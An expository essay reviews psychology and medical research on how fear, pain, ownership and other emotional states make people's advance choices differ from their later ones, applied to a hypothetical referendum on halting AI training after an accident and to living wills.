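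In *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that they had become much more averse to risk. To test whether fear could be responsible, they showed a horror film to some participants in a laboratory experiment. Those participants had a 27% lower "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed sum that someone considers exactly as good as a gamble, than participants who had not seen the film. After a drop of this size, someone who would normally accept no less than $100 for a lottery ticket would accept $73.

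The failed replications are not direct evidence against the horror film and electric shock results, because both frighten people more than a chart does. Together, the studies suggest that intense fear reduces risk-taking, while a passing thought of danger may have no effect on it. The survey is weaker evidence about fear, since a crisis also changes people's wealth and the returns they expect from investments.

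Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more averse to risk than other people, but do not give losses more weight relative to gains. Anxiety may therefore make people prefer a certain outcome to an uncertain one without making them more afraid of losing money. But a disorder that lasts for years may affect choices differently from a night of fear.

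These studies measured how fear changes people's choices but did not ask people to predict those changes, so they cannot show whether people anticipate them. They also gave people a safe option, such as keeping the money. A voter deciding after an AI accident whether training should continue has no safe option. Letting it continue risks another accident, while stopping it risks unemployment or falling behind a rival country. Fear may make her want certainty, but we cannot tell from that how she would vote.

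### Hurry and nearness

An emergency can both bring an event close and leave people little time to think. Nearness alone could change a decision. *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* (Muda, Niszczota and colleagues, 2018) introduces an experiment on 137 people in Poland with the example of someone who confidently books a bungee jump at home but may refuse to jump once on the platform.

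Participants chose between lotteries that the researchers would draw four weeks later. The lotteries in each pair had the same average payout, but one was riskier, such as a 1% chance of 1,500 złoty (about $400) against a 50% chance of 30 złoty. When participants returned for the draw, they learned that they could choose again. Their first answers were real advance choices because they had expected them to be final.

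The share of riskier choices rose from 51% to 56%, although Muda and colleagues had expected it to fall. To check whether seeing the lotteries twice had simply made people bolder, they had another 85 people choose twice in one session, with an immediate draw both times. In that group the share hardly changed.

Participants' emotions grew stronger as the draw came near, but this does not clearly explain why they took more risks. They reported more negative feelings on the second visit, and electrodes on their fingers measured a stronger sweat response. Yet the sweat response increased among women, while the riskier choices came mainly from men. Muda and colleagues had not planned to compare the sexes, so this pattern could be due to chance.

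The students who agreed to tell a funny story became more cautious as the moment approached, while the lottery players became bolder. This may be because the students risked embarrassment, whereas every lottery offered either a prize or nothing. Muda and colleagues acknowledge that people might have been more cautious if they could have lost money. In the referendum, an approaching halt might therefore frighten a voter whose job depends on AI and encourage one who expects to gain from the halt.

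A deadline differs from closeness to an event because it also limits the time for thinking. Someone with ten minutes to decide may consider only the most obvious options or become anxious about the time limit itself. The students and lottery players were close to the event but had no such limit, so their choices are weak evidence of how a deadline affects people.

To find out whether people foresee their own hurried choices, researchers could ask people who are not rushed how they would choose with, say, thirty seconds to decide, then put the same people in that position. Without such a comparison, even a clear effect of deadlines on risk-taking would not show whether people had expected it. The nurse, for example, might know that she decides badly in a rush, and could have voted for an automatic halt for that reason.

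### Owning and losing

The mug owners described earlier wanted more than three times as much for their mugs as other people would pay. This is an example of the endowment effect, in which people value something more because they own it. Economists usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency for losses to affect people more than equal gains. Unlike buyers, owners who think about selling face a loss, so Van Boven and colleagues treat owning something as a mildly hot state.

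Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found that even people who have heard of the effect underestimate it. Some of the students who guessed the other side's price had learned about the effect in a lecture that described an almost identical mug experiment, but their guesses were no more accurate than the other students'.

To see whether the error costs people money, Van Boven and colleagues had some students act as buyers' agents. Each agent received $10 and could make one offer for an owner's mug. If the owner accepted, the agent kept the rest of the money; if not, the agent got nothing. The agents offered $4.92 on average, the owners wanted $6.83, and only 19% of the offers succeeded. The agents earned an average of 75 cents each, but would have averaged $2.15 by offering $6.50.

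In a later round with a nicer-looking mug, 11 of the agents first imagined owning one and said what they would ask for it. Their average was $5.45, while the real owners asked $7.38. A quarter of all the agents' offers succeeded. Imagining ownership did not raise the agents' offers, which stayed close to the price they had imagined asking. They apparently predicted the owners' reaction from their own imagined one, which was wrong.

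The error also seems to be larger for more appealing objects. Van Boven and colleagues' *Changing Places* describes an experiment in which buyers underestimated owners' prices by $1.41 for a bar of chocolate and by 56 cents for a highlighter pen. This fits the idea that non-owners fail to imagine an emotional attachment.

Weaver and Frederick, in *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, argue that owners ask high prices because they are reluctant to make a bad deal, not because the thought of losing the object pains them. The campus shop sold the mugs for $5.95, and the students may have had a rough idea of this price, although nobody told them. An owner who asks $6 may not want to sell a mug for less than it normally costs. In that case the agents misjudged how people bargain, and the experiments have less to do with hot states.

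People would be right to avoid losses if losses hurt as much as loss aversion implies. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested whether they do by giving 51 students $5 each and tossing a coin to decide whether they won another $5 or lost $3. Beforehand, the students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5. The losers were happier than they had predicted, both straight after the toss and ten minutes later. The winners felt about as good as they had predicted.

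Kermer and colleagues also asked roughly half the students to predict what they would be thinking ten minutes later. Those who lost had mostly expected to feel disappointed, but most were thinking that they still had $2 more than when they arrived. In another experiment, people who lost $4 of their $5 in a long guessing game were about as happy as people who won $4.

The sums were tiny, and the losers could easily console themselves that the money had been a gift, which someone who loses a salary cannot do. Kermer and colleagues accept that some losses affect people more than equal gains, but they argue that even then people overestimate the effect.

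The agents underestimated how hard owners would be to persuade, and the gamblers overestimated how bad losing would feel. Both errors can occur over the same mug. An owner sets her price before she sells, so the price depends on how much she expects to miss the mug. If she overestimates this, she will ask too much. A buyer who has no mug to lose doesn't share her worry and will offer too little. After selling, the owner may hardly think about the mug again. This is a reconstruction, because nobody followed the same people through all of these stages, but it removes the apparent contradiction between the two errors.

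The gamblers expected losing to matter much more than the agents did, partly because the gamblers already had the $5 in hand and knew exactly what they might lose, while the agents had to imagine having something to lose. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) draw a related distinction between underestimates, which arise when a calm person tries to imagine a hot state, and overestimates of a reaction to an event, which people can make without being in a particularly hot or cold state.

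Suppose a voter with no connection to AI supports the 90-day rule in the spring, then takes a job at a data centre. When the halt threatens her job, she may fight it far harder than she would have predicted. If she loses the job anyway, she may cope better than she had feared. A poll taken during the fight would find strong opposition, part of which would rest on overestimates of how bad losing the job would be.

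### More cautious or less

Fear of embarrassment and disgust made people more cautious than they had foreseen, and mug owners were more reluctant to give up their mugs than non-owners expected. Other states have the opposite effect. Craving made the smokers in Sayette's study less patient than they had expected, and losing a first gamble made the students in Barkan's study more willing to take a second. The prospect of a loss may therefore make people cling to what they have, while a loss they have already suffered may lead them to gamble to win it back.

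A voter who knows that calm people misjudge themselves still has to decide which way to correct. If she assumes that pressure makes everyone more timid, she will prepare for officials who hesitate but not for those who gamble, and if she assumes it makes everyone reckless, she will do the reverse. Caution can also lead to different choices on the same night, since fear of another accident favours declaring a halt quickly, while fear of being publicly wrong favours waiting for more evidence.

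The voter could instead ask, for each part of the rule, what state people will be in when they apply it. The official who has to start the halt will probably be afraid of making a costly mistake in public, so she might worry that the official will act too late. By the tenth week, many of the people calling for an early restart may have already lost income. If they behave like Barkan's students, they will accept a greater risk of another accident than they would have in the spring.

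## From private choices to judgments about public measures

Most people in these experiments made choices for themselves, such as whether to dance, what to eat or how long to wait for a cigarette, and they experienced the results. A voter in the referendum is choosing how a whole country will respond to an accident, and her vote will almost certainly not change the outcome. People who mispredict their own choices may therefore still predict correctly what they will want a government to do.

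### Why a vote might be different

Part of the difference is that the students who refused to dance avoided real embarrassment, while a voter doesn't have to endure anything to answer a question about a halt on AI training. She may therefore give the same answer whether the accident is two years away or happened last night. But her answer can also depend on her mood, because if she knows that her ballot won't decide the outcome, she can indulge her fear or anger more freely than she would if the decision were hers alone.

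Many voters also take their position from a party or a principle. Someone who opposes all state control of research doesn't need to imagine the accident to vote against the halt, and may oppose it just as firmly afterwards. But fear could weaken such loyalties. Valentino, Vasilopoulos and Foucault expected fear to make people rely less on their existing political dispositions. They were writing about elections held at times of heightened threat, such as the 2015 terrorist attacks in France. The parties might also change their positions after an accident.

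Finally, a halt affects everyone, so a voter may consider what is fair rather than what she would like for herself. Her mood might matter less to that question, but judging fairness often requires guessing what someone else experiences. Van Boven and colleagues describe a policy maker who underestimates craving and therefore exaggerates how well addicts can control their habit. The policy maker gets the policy wrong despite having nothing personal at stake. The empathy gap should therefore matter most for measures whose merits depend on how something feels.

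### Judging interrogation while cold or tired

The rules on torture are an example. The 1984 United Nations convention defines torture partly by the severity of the pain or suffering it causes, so anyone applying the definition has to estimate how much a practice hurts. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) reported four experiments on whether people's own discomfort affects this estimate. Participants read about an interrogation practice, such as exposure to cold, sleep deprivation or solitary confinement, and judged how painful and how ethical it was. Some participants were cold, tired or socially excluded while they answered, so they felt a mild version of the same distress.

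These participants were more likely to call the matching practice torture and to say that it should be forbidden. They were judging a public rule that would apply to strangers, and they had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. So the empathy gap also affects judgments about policy.

As with the gym-goers' answers about thirst, either group could have been wrong, or both. In a later law article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that the comfortable group was wrong, and that the law defines torture too narrowly because of the same error. This is plausible, since a little cold or tiredness is surely milder than an interrogation. But briefly experiencing something can also mislead people. Van Boven and colleagues describe research in which people who simulated a disability felt more sympathy for disabled people but thought them less competent. Simulating blindness, for example,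 had shown them what it is like to become blind, but not to live with blindness.

The interrogation results also need large independent replications, because other striking effects of bodily states have not held up. Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014) repeated an experiment in which holding a hot pack rather than a cold one had supposedly made people less selfish. They found no evidence of this effect among 861 participants in three laboratories. Their result doesn't directly undermine the interrogation studies, because feeling cold gives people some information about what cold is like, whereas a warm hand has no obvious connection with generosity.

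The length of an AI halt depends less on how an experience feels than on the chance of another accident and the losses from stopping. The interrogation studies are better evidence about other parts of the response, such as compensation. Calm voters might set it too low for people who spent hours in pain waiting for an ambulance.

### General rules and particular patients

Advance choices about public measures are usually general rules, and people may abandon a rule when they see a particular case. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, surveyed 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In the main scenario, several patients needed the only ventilator and would die without it. With it, Patient A had a 25% chance of surviving and could then expect to live 11 years, while Patient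 B had a 21% chance and could then expect to live 15 years. Some participants also saw a third patient.

After choosing a patient, participants picked their favourite of ten rationing policies. Three of these clearly favoured one patient. Choosing the highest chance of survival favoured A, while choosing the longest life expectancy favoured B when there was no third patient. The third policy multiplied chance of survival by life expectancy, which gave 2.75 years for A and 3.15 for B, so it also favoured B.

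Of the 770 laypeople who preferred one of these three policies, 43% had chosen a patient whom their own policy would have turned away, as had 44% of the 494 clinicians. Heydari and colleagues suggest that this may be a hot-cold gap, in which people think coolly about a policy for unidentified future patients but become emotional when they have to choose between two people. Some participants did describe the task as stressful or disturbing.

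But the survey described the patients with only a few numbers, and the researchers did not vary how emotional the choice was. Their figures also suggest that arithmetic was part of the problem. Among people who favoured one of the two simple policies, only 31% of laypeople and 27% of clinicians contradicted it when choosing a patient. This implies that nearly 60% of the laypeople who favoured multiplying, and about 56% of the clinicians, chose a patient whom the multiplication would have rejected, and many of them had probably not done the calculation.

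Heydari and colleagues think it more likely that people form their preferences on the spot, from whatever options they see. Another of their results supports this. When they added a patient who was worse off than B in both respects, the share of clinicians choosing B rose from 37% to 45%. Adding this patient gave clinicians no reason to prefer B to A, but made B look better by comparison. Carelessness is a less convincing explanation, since only 2% of laypeople and 3% of clinicians failed checks in which one patient was plainly the better choice.

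Participants always answered the policy question second, so some may have picked a policy to justify the choice they had just made. Heydari and colleagues point out that this would have hidden some inconsistency rather than created it. They also consider the objection that people can favour one policy and still care about other things. They reply that a policy is meant to apply to every case, and that few participants took the chance to describe a more nuanced one. This reply is only partly convincing. Someone may doubt that a simple rule always picks the right patient and still think it is best for a hospital because staff can apply it quickly and predictably.

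Heydari and colleagues conclude that hospitals need predetermined policies, applied by people who are not treating the patients. That would make decisions more consistent, but the experiment cannot show whether the participants' mistake was in the policy or in the choice of patient. A policy also may not be enough. More than half of American states had published guidelines for allocating ventilators by May 2020, yet Heydari and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often decided for themselves on the spot.

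The same problem could arise in the referendum even if no one were frightened. A voter might support a 90-day halt for all developers, then object when it closes a small company that had nothing to do with the accident. If a poll found that support for the halt had fallen, fear might explain little of the drop.

### Fear and anger after September 2001

When an event arouses strong emotion, its effect on public opinion depends on which emotion it arouses. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers first surveyed them nine days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Eight weeks later, they showed half of the participants news material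 chosen to arouse fear and the other half material chosen to arouse anger, then surveyed them again.

The frightened participants thought terrorism was a greater risk and planned more precautions, while the angry ones did the opposite. The same pattern appeared among people whose fear or anger the researchers had not induced. Men gave lower estimates of risk than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

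Carpenter (2003), in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, reports that anger also increased support for deporting foreigners with invalid visas, while fear led people to favour a more conciliatory foreign policy. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for political leanings. This is some of the best evidence that emotion affects what people want from governments, because the sample was large and representative and the researchers assigned the emotions at random.

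Lerner and Keltner's earlier paper, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), explains why fear and anger might have opposite effects. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Lerner and Keltner attribute this to how certain people feel about what is happening and how much control they think anyone has over it. Anger typically comes with a sense of certainty and control, while fear typically comes without either.

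If researchers had grouped the frightened and the angry Americans together as "aroused", their opposite reactions might have cancelled out. The researchers could then have compared this group with calm people and concluded that emotion hardly affects public opinion. The same could happen in a poll after an AI accident if angry voters were confident that the government could control AI and frightened voters doubted that anyone could.

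The experiment is weaker evidence about the hot-cold gap itself because it assigned no one to a calm group. It shows how frightened people differed from angry ones, but not how far either group had moved from what they would have wanted in August 2001. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict their own reaction.

In *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) distinguish seeing a threat from feeling anxious about it. A serious threat to national security typically increases support for military action, but they argue that anxiety may reduce that support by making people more averse to risk. If so, two voters who agree about how dangerous AI is could still want different measures because one of them is more anxious.

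WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) describes experiments by the psychologist Alan Lambert and colleagues, who found that anger, rather than fear, shifts political attitudes. Psychologists had long assumed that fear makes people want strict rules and strong leaders, but earlier studies had not measured emotion to check. However, Giner-Sorolla's *Anger and Fear Toward Terrorism* reports an experiment with British participants in which fear and anger each predicted both offensive and defensive reactions. The dancing experiments had also found little difference between the two emotions. Overall, the evidence that fear and anger change estimates of risk differently is stronger than the evidence that they lead people to support different policies.

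In Giner-Sorolla's experiment, participants were angrier at terrorist groups that seemed more unjust and more afraid of groups that seemed more powerful. If people react to AI accidents in the same way, they would be mostly angry at a company that ignored warnings and mostly afraid of a system that nobody could switch off. Anger may also make people look harder for someone to blame. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that Americans gave more causes for the September 11 attacks when the researchers had made them angry than when they had made them sad.

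A spring voter predicting her reaction therefore has to guess what kind of accident will happen as well as how upset she will be. The phrase "after an AI accident" may be too vague for her to know whether to expect fear or anger.

### Predicting a divided public

Elected representatives have to predict how other people will react, including people who voted against them. O'Brien and Ellsworth's *Polar Opposites* (The Jury Expert, 2012) reports two studies in which people ignored their own cold or thirst when judging a political opponent, which suggests how such predictions could go wrong. In the first, 120 students answered either at a freezing bus stop or in the university library. In the second, 141 students ate salty snacks, and the researchers randomly chose which of them also got water. Everyone then said whether hunger, thirst or cold was worst for a lost hiker.

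| Participants, and the answer counted | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors: cold was worst | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors: cold was worst | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty: thirst was worst | 71% | 37% |
| Not thirsty: thirst was worst | 20% | 26% |

Being thirsty raised the figure by 51 points for a similar hiker but by only 11 for an opponent. O'Brien and Ellsworth conclude that thirst did not affect judgments of opponents at all, but the study is too small to show that. With about 35 people in each group, the 11-point difference could be due to chance, but a moderate real effect could also have gone undetected.

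They also tried a question closer to public policy, asking 62 University of Michigan students, either before or after lunch, what share of a university's budget should go on food. Hungry students wanted their own university to spend 19%, and those who had eaten wanted 11%. When the question was about Ohio State, a rival university, both groups said about 11%. The hungry students may not have projected their hunger onto their rivals. Self-interest is another explanation, since a bigger food budget at Ohio State would not have fed Michigan students.

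If representatives behave like these students, a frightened one will assume that her own supporters are frightened too, but she won't assume this of the other party's supporters. She may even assume that they are not frightened. *Counter-Projection in a Polarized Political Climate* (Denning, 2022) examines a tendency to assume that other people have traits, morals and preferences opposite to one's own. After an accident that frightened everyone, a representative who wants a longer halt might therefore expect fierce resistance from the other party's voters, even though they want one too.

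Nordgren and colleagues suggested that lawmakers try interrogation practices on themselves before deciding whether to allow them. O'Brien and Ellsworth argue that this might not help if the lawmakers see suspected terrorists as too different from themselves to feel the same pain. The lawmakers might then even become more willing to accept the practices.

Representatives may also misjudge the public as a whole. Van Boven and colleagues report that people rated their own reactions to the September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as more intense than other people's. The difference faded as their emotions subsided. A representative could therefore underestimate the public's distress most in the first few days after such an event, when she may have to vote on emergency measures.

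People also seem to think less about emotion, and more about social norms and pressure, when they predict how a group will behave than when they predict how an individual will. A representative who asks how "the electorate" will respond to a halt may think mainly about party loyalty and overlook fear that she would expect in a particular constituent. But party loyalty may predict votes better than fear does, so thinking about one person's feelings would not necessarily improve her forecast.

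People may think they feel emotions more strongly than others do, yet they can also think others face more risk. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (The Washington Post, 2003) reports that in surveys after the September 11 attacks, people put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Both estimates were far too high. A representative might similarly see herself as more upset than her voters and still think that they have more to fear.

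### The missing comparison

None of these studies asked citizens what they wanted done about a possible disaster, then asked the same citizens again after it had happened, while they were still frightened or angry. Lerner and colleagues ran both of their surveys after the attacks. The interrogation experiments compared different people, and the rationing study asked about choices and policies within a few minutes.

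Research on real attacks usually covers only a short period afterwards. *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?* (2022) lists recent studies that followed public reactions for three to 30 days, and notes that much less is known about how long the effects last. The longest of these studies would cover only a third of a 90-day halt.

Asking people after a disaster what they used to want is a poor substitute for asking them beforehand. In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) followed a representative sample of Americans from late 2001 to late 2002. Participants' estimates of the risk of terrorism changed over the year, but they did not notice the change. A voter who now wants the data centres closed might likewise believe she always wanted that.

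In a direct test, researchers would ask people in advance which measure they want if a specified event occurs, and which they expect to want on the day it happens. Only the second answer is a forecast that could turn out wrong. The researchers would ask the same people which measure they want within days of the event and again some months later, measuring fear and anger separately each time. They would also need to record what people had learned in the meantime.

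Researchers cannot predict when an AI accident will happen, but they could run such a study on a disaster that recurs often, such as flooding. They could ask residents of a flood-prone region in a dry summer whether they would support compulsory evacuation, then ask again when the river rose. Residents of towns that escaped the flood would show how much opinion had changed for other reasons. Unlike most citizens facing an AI accident, however, many residents would have been through a flood before.

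## Medical decisions made in advance

Medical researchers can ask the same people what they want before, during and after an event, a comparison that research on public opinion lacks. They can do this because doctors know roughly when a pregnant woman will go into labour and which patients are likely to become seriously ill.

### Living wills, proxies and Ulysses contracts

An advance directive tells doctors how to treat someone who can no longer make decisions. The best-known kind is the living will, a set of instructions such as not to use a ventilator if the patient is in a permanent coma. A living will takes effect only when the patient cannot decide and is in a condition that the document describes.

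People who would rather not predict their own wishes can instead appoint someone they trust, often a relative, as a proxy to decide for them if they become unable to. In the United States, they usually do this with a document called a durable power of attorney for health care.

Some psychiatric patients make a Ulysses contract. Someone with bipolar disorder, for example, might agree while well to a hospital admission that they expect to refuse during their next manic episode. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* traces the name to Homer's hero, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens, and told them to ignore his pleas for release.

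Doctors usually consult a living will when a patient cannot express any wish, such as one in a coma. A Ulysses contract is a much clearer case of precommitment, because under it doctors may have to treat someone who is awake and insisting on going home.

### Anaesthesia before, during and after labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, studied 18 women from a natural childbirth class to see how their wishes about pain relief changed during childbirth. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) describe the results in *Enough*. A month beforehand, the women tended to want to avoid anaesthesia, and this preference stayed fairly stable until active labour began, when the cervix had opened to 4 or 5 centimetres. They then became more concerned with avoiding pain, and still were at 8 to 10 centimetres. After the birth, they again preferred to avoid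 anaesthesia for their next delivery.

The most important finding is that the women returned to their earlier preference after the pain had gone. If learning how much labour hurts had changed their minds, the new preference should have lasted, because they knew even more about labour once it was over. They may no longer have appreciated how bad the pain had been, like the participants in the ice-water experiment who underestimated the influence of pain once they were comfortable again.

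The women may also have remembered the pain well and still thought a natural birth was worth it. They reported what they wanted, which is different from predicting what they would want in labour, so the change doesn't prove that labour surprised them.

The word "discount" in the study's title points to another explanation, present bias. Suppose a woman rates the pain of labour at 10 and the satisfaction of a natural birth, felt a day later, at 15. She divides each figure by one plus the number of days she has to wait. Thirty days ahead, the pain counts for 10/31, or 0.32, and the satisfaction for 15/32, or 0.47, so she refuses anaesthesia. Once the pain has arrived, it counts for the full 10, while the satisfaction counts for 15/2, or 7.5, so she asks for relief. When she thinks about her next child, both are far away again, so she goes back to refusing. In this invented example, present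 bias produces the whole pattern even though she never misjudges how labour feels.

Eighteen women is a very small sample, and women who join a natural childbirth class are probably more eager than most to avoid anaesthesia. Their answers after the birth were also choices made in advance, because they concerned a future child, so a woman who planned to avoid anaesthesia next time did not necessarily regret having had it this time.

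### Wishes about staying alive

Many living wills deal with life-sustaining treatments such as ventilators and resuscitation. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which people kept an average of 71% of their preferences about these treatments, with a range of 57% to 89% across studies. They write that almost a third of preferences changed over periods as short as two years. Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 24 studies in *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (2014) and reported that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of them. In a Spanish study of 85 older people, *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), 86% kept their preferences for 18 months.

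These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often answers would match by chance. If everyone had an 80% chance of refusing a treatment each time they were asked, whatever they had said before, 68% would still give the same answer twice. Part of the apparent stability may therefore come from questions that most people answer the same way.

Strong judgments can change too. *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time* summarises research by Lisa Lockhart, Peter Ditto and colleagues, who asked older adults whether certain conditions would be better or worse than death. For coma, uncontrolled chronic pain and two other severe conditions, between a quarter and a third of the people who first answered "worse" later answered "better".

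Fagerlin and Schneider also cite research in which 401 people over 65 gave three yearly interviews about whether they would want each of four treatments in four imagined illnesses. The researchers interviewed 88 of them again about two weeks after a hospital stay of more than 48 hours. These people wanted less life-sustaining treatment than they had before the stay, but several months later they wanted almost as much as before. The drop was larger for resuscitation and artificial feeding than for less invasive treatments.

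According to Fagerlin and Schneider, people have trouble recognising that their views have changed, which makes them less likely to update a living will.

The dip also conflicts with the common idea that people cling to life more as they get sicker, though there is evidence for that idea too. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin and colleagues (1990) asked people whether they would accept gruelling chemotherapy to live three months longer. About 42% of cancer patients said they would, compared with 10% of healthy people. But this study compared separate groups of people, and its patients had a life-threatening disease, whereas the people leaving hospital were answering questions about imagined illnesses. Illness doesn't seem to change everyone's wishes in the same direction.

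### The will to live

Wishes can also change within a day. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. The typical change was less than 10 millimetres over both 12 hours and 30 days. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 millimetres over 30 days. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general wellbeing were the main predictors of will to live.

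The larger figures are easy to misread because a single mark that was careless or made on a terrible night is enough to make a patient's largest gap wide. The average stay was 22 days, so a typical patient could make more than 40 marks. The median is a better guide to an ordinary day, but the maximum is more relevant to a doctor deciding whether to act on a request to die that a patient made during one bad evening.

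Psychiatric News reports that Chochinov and Tataryn later grouped the same patients by how their will to live developed over the whole stay. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) groups 107 patients in Portugal and Spain the same way, using one rating a day from each patient for up to 30 days.

| Will to live over the period | Canadian patients | Portuguese and Spanish patients |
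|---|---|---|
| Stayed high | 58% | 54% |
| Stayed moderate | 11% | 17% |
| Stayed low | 3% | 4% |
| Fell | 18% | 22% |
| Rose | 10% | 3% |

More than half of the patients in both studies kept a strong will to live. Their ratings could still have swung widely, because Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's ratings, and a line can be flat even if the ratings vary widely around it. The studies also included only patients well enough to take part, who in Canada were only 29% of those admitted.

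### Why wishes change

A change of mind can come from arousal, adaptation to an illness, new information or unreliable measurement. How long the new wish lasts offers some clues about the cause. A wish that comes from pain or fear should fade as the pain or fear does, as the women's wish for anaesthesia did, while one that comes from adaptation should last. Fagerlin and Schneider describe healthy people who would rather die than live with a disability, but who often change their minds once they become disabled.

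People often know little about treatment and their legal rights when they write a living will. Fagerlin and Schneider report that people grossly overestimate how well resuscitation works, and that only 46% of people in Oregon, which had held two referendums on assisted suicide, knew that patients could legally stop life-sustaining treatment. The patients who left hospital may have wanted less invasive treatment because they had learned what it is like. But that knowledge should have had a lasting effect unless they forgot it, and the effect had apparently disappeared a few months later.

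Changes in people's treatment choices can come from how the question is worded rather than from illness. In an experiment that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 older people considered the same treatment, with the same medical facts, under different descriptions. When the description was negative, 12% chose the treatment, compared with 18% when it used the wording of an existing advance directive and 30% when it was positive. Across the descriptions, 77% of participants changed their minds at least once.

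Some of these people may never have had a settled preference. Random errors can also look like a change of mind followed by a return to the original view, since someone who ticks the wrong box once will probably tick the right one next time. But random errors would not make a whole group report wanting less treatment after leaving hospital, so something else must explain the dip.

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The changes were associated with patients' health, their emotions and how well they understood their prognosis. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment.

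The review probably makes patients' wishes look less stable than they are. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview. Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that occasional interviews miss a lot of change, but some of the increase arises because each interview gives patients another chance to change their answer. If patients have a 10% chance of changing their answer at each interview after the first, 10% will have changed at least once after two interviews and 47% after seven.

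Reviewers can also describe the same evidence very differently. Murali and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of patients in a study by Campos and colleagues changed their goals over six years. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) cites the same study as evidence of considerable shifts.

Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that research had concentrated on specific treatments and neglected what matters most to older people. But Murali and colleagues also studied broad goals, such as living longer or being comfortable, and found them no more stable than specific preferences.

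### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider think living wills have failed as public policy. For the policy to work, they argue, people must write living wills, know what they will want and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is deciding, and that person must understand and follow it. They believe American practice falls short on all five points and always will.

When they wrote, only about 18% of Americans had a living will. Many people may have had good reasons for not writing one. In two large studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Researchers also checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had living wills and found the form in only 16% of the charts.

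Better drafting has not solved the problem of stating wishes clearly. The first living wills were too general to guide doctors. Later ones were more specific, but contained more questions than patients could understand. The next versions covered patients' values, but these were again general statements that were hard to apply to a particular case.

Even a clear living will may take effect too late. Fagerlin and Schneider describe research by Joan Teno and colleagues, who found that doctors and families did not think a directive applied until the patient was "absolutely, hopelessly ill", and by then further treatment looked pointless anyway. The researchers found no sign that doctors were deliberately ignoring directives. Dying is often hard to recognise. On the day before they die, patients with heart failure still have a median estimated 50% chance of living another six months.

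Fagerlin and Schneider recommend appointing a proxy instead of writing a living will. Appointing a proxy requires fewer and simpler choices, and the proxy knows more when the decision is made than the patient could have known years earlier. They would still consider a living will for someone with strong, specific wishes whose medical situation is clear and whose crisis is close.

Proxies make mistakes too. In the studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, relatives correctly predicted about 70% of patients' choices, close to the 71% of preferences that patients themselves kept over time. The two figures measure different things, but they give little reason to think that a relative's guess is better than the patient's old instructions. In one trial, reading the living will did not make relatives' predictions more accurate, but it did help emergency doctors who had never met the patient.

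If people predict others' reactions by first imagining their own, as Van Boven and colleagues propose, proxies will bring their own wishes into the decision. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* (Maksimovic, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that fits this idea, in which people choosing for a patient were more likely to follow their own wishes when the patient's were unclear. Proxies may also be in a hot state. Fagerlin and Schneider themselves mention relatives who are overwhelmed or desperate to keep the patient alive.

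The strongest reply to their argument comes from a randomised trial by Detering and colleagues, which Tay, Vlaev and Massaro (2022) describe in *The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*. It involved 309 hospital patients aged 80 or over. Half received information about planning their care and help doing so, and the other half received usual care. Among those who died within six months, patients who had received help were much more likely to have had the end-of-life care they wanted. This is good evidence that planning can work, but the patients were already old and in hospital, so it is weaker evidence about a form that a healthy person signs decades before needing it.

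Living wills may also help families. In one study, they reduced the distress of relatives who had recently withdrawn life support. Fagerlin and Schneider reply that the documents give people unjustified confidence, since they don't make relatives' choices more accurate. Their objection is fair if the only goal is to follow the patient's wishes, but many patients also care about what their family goes through.

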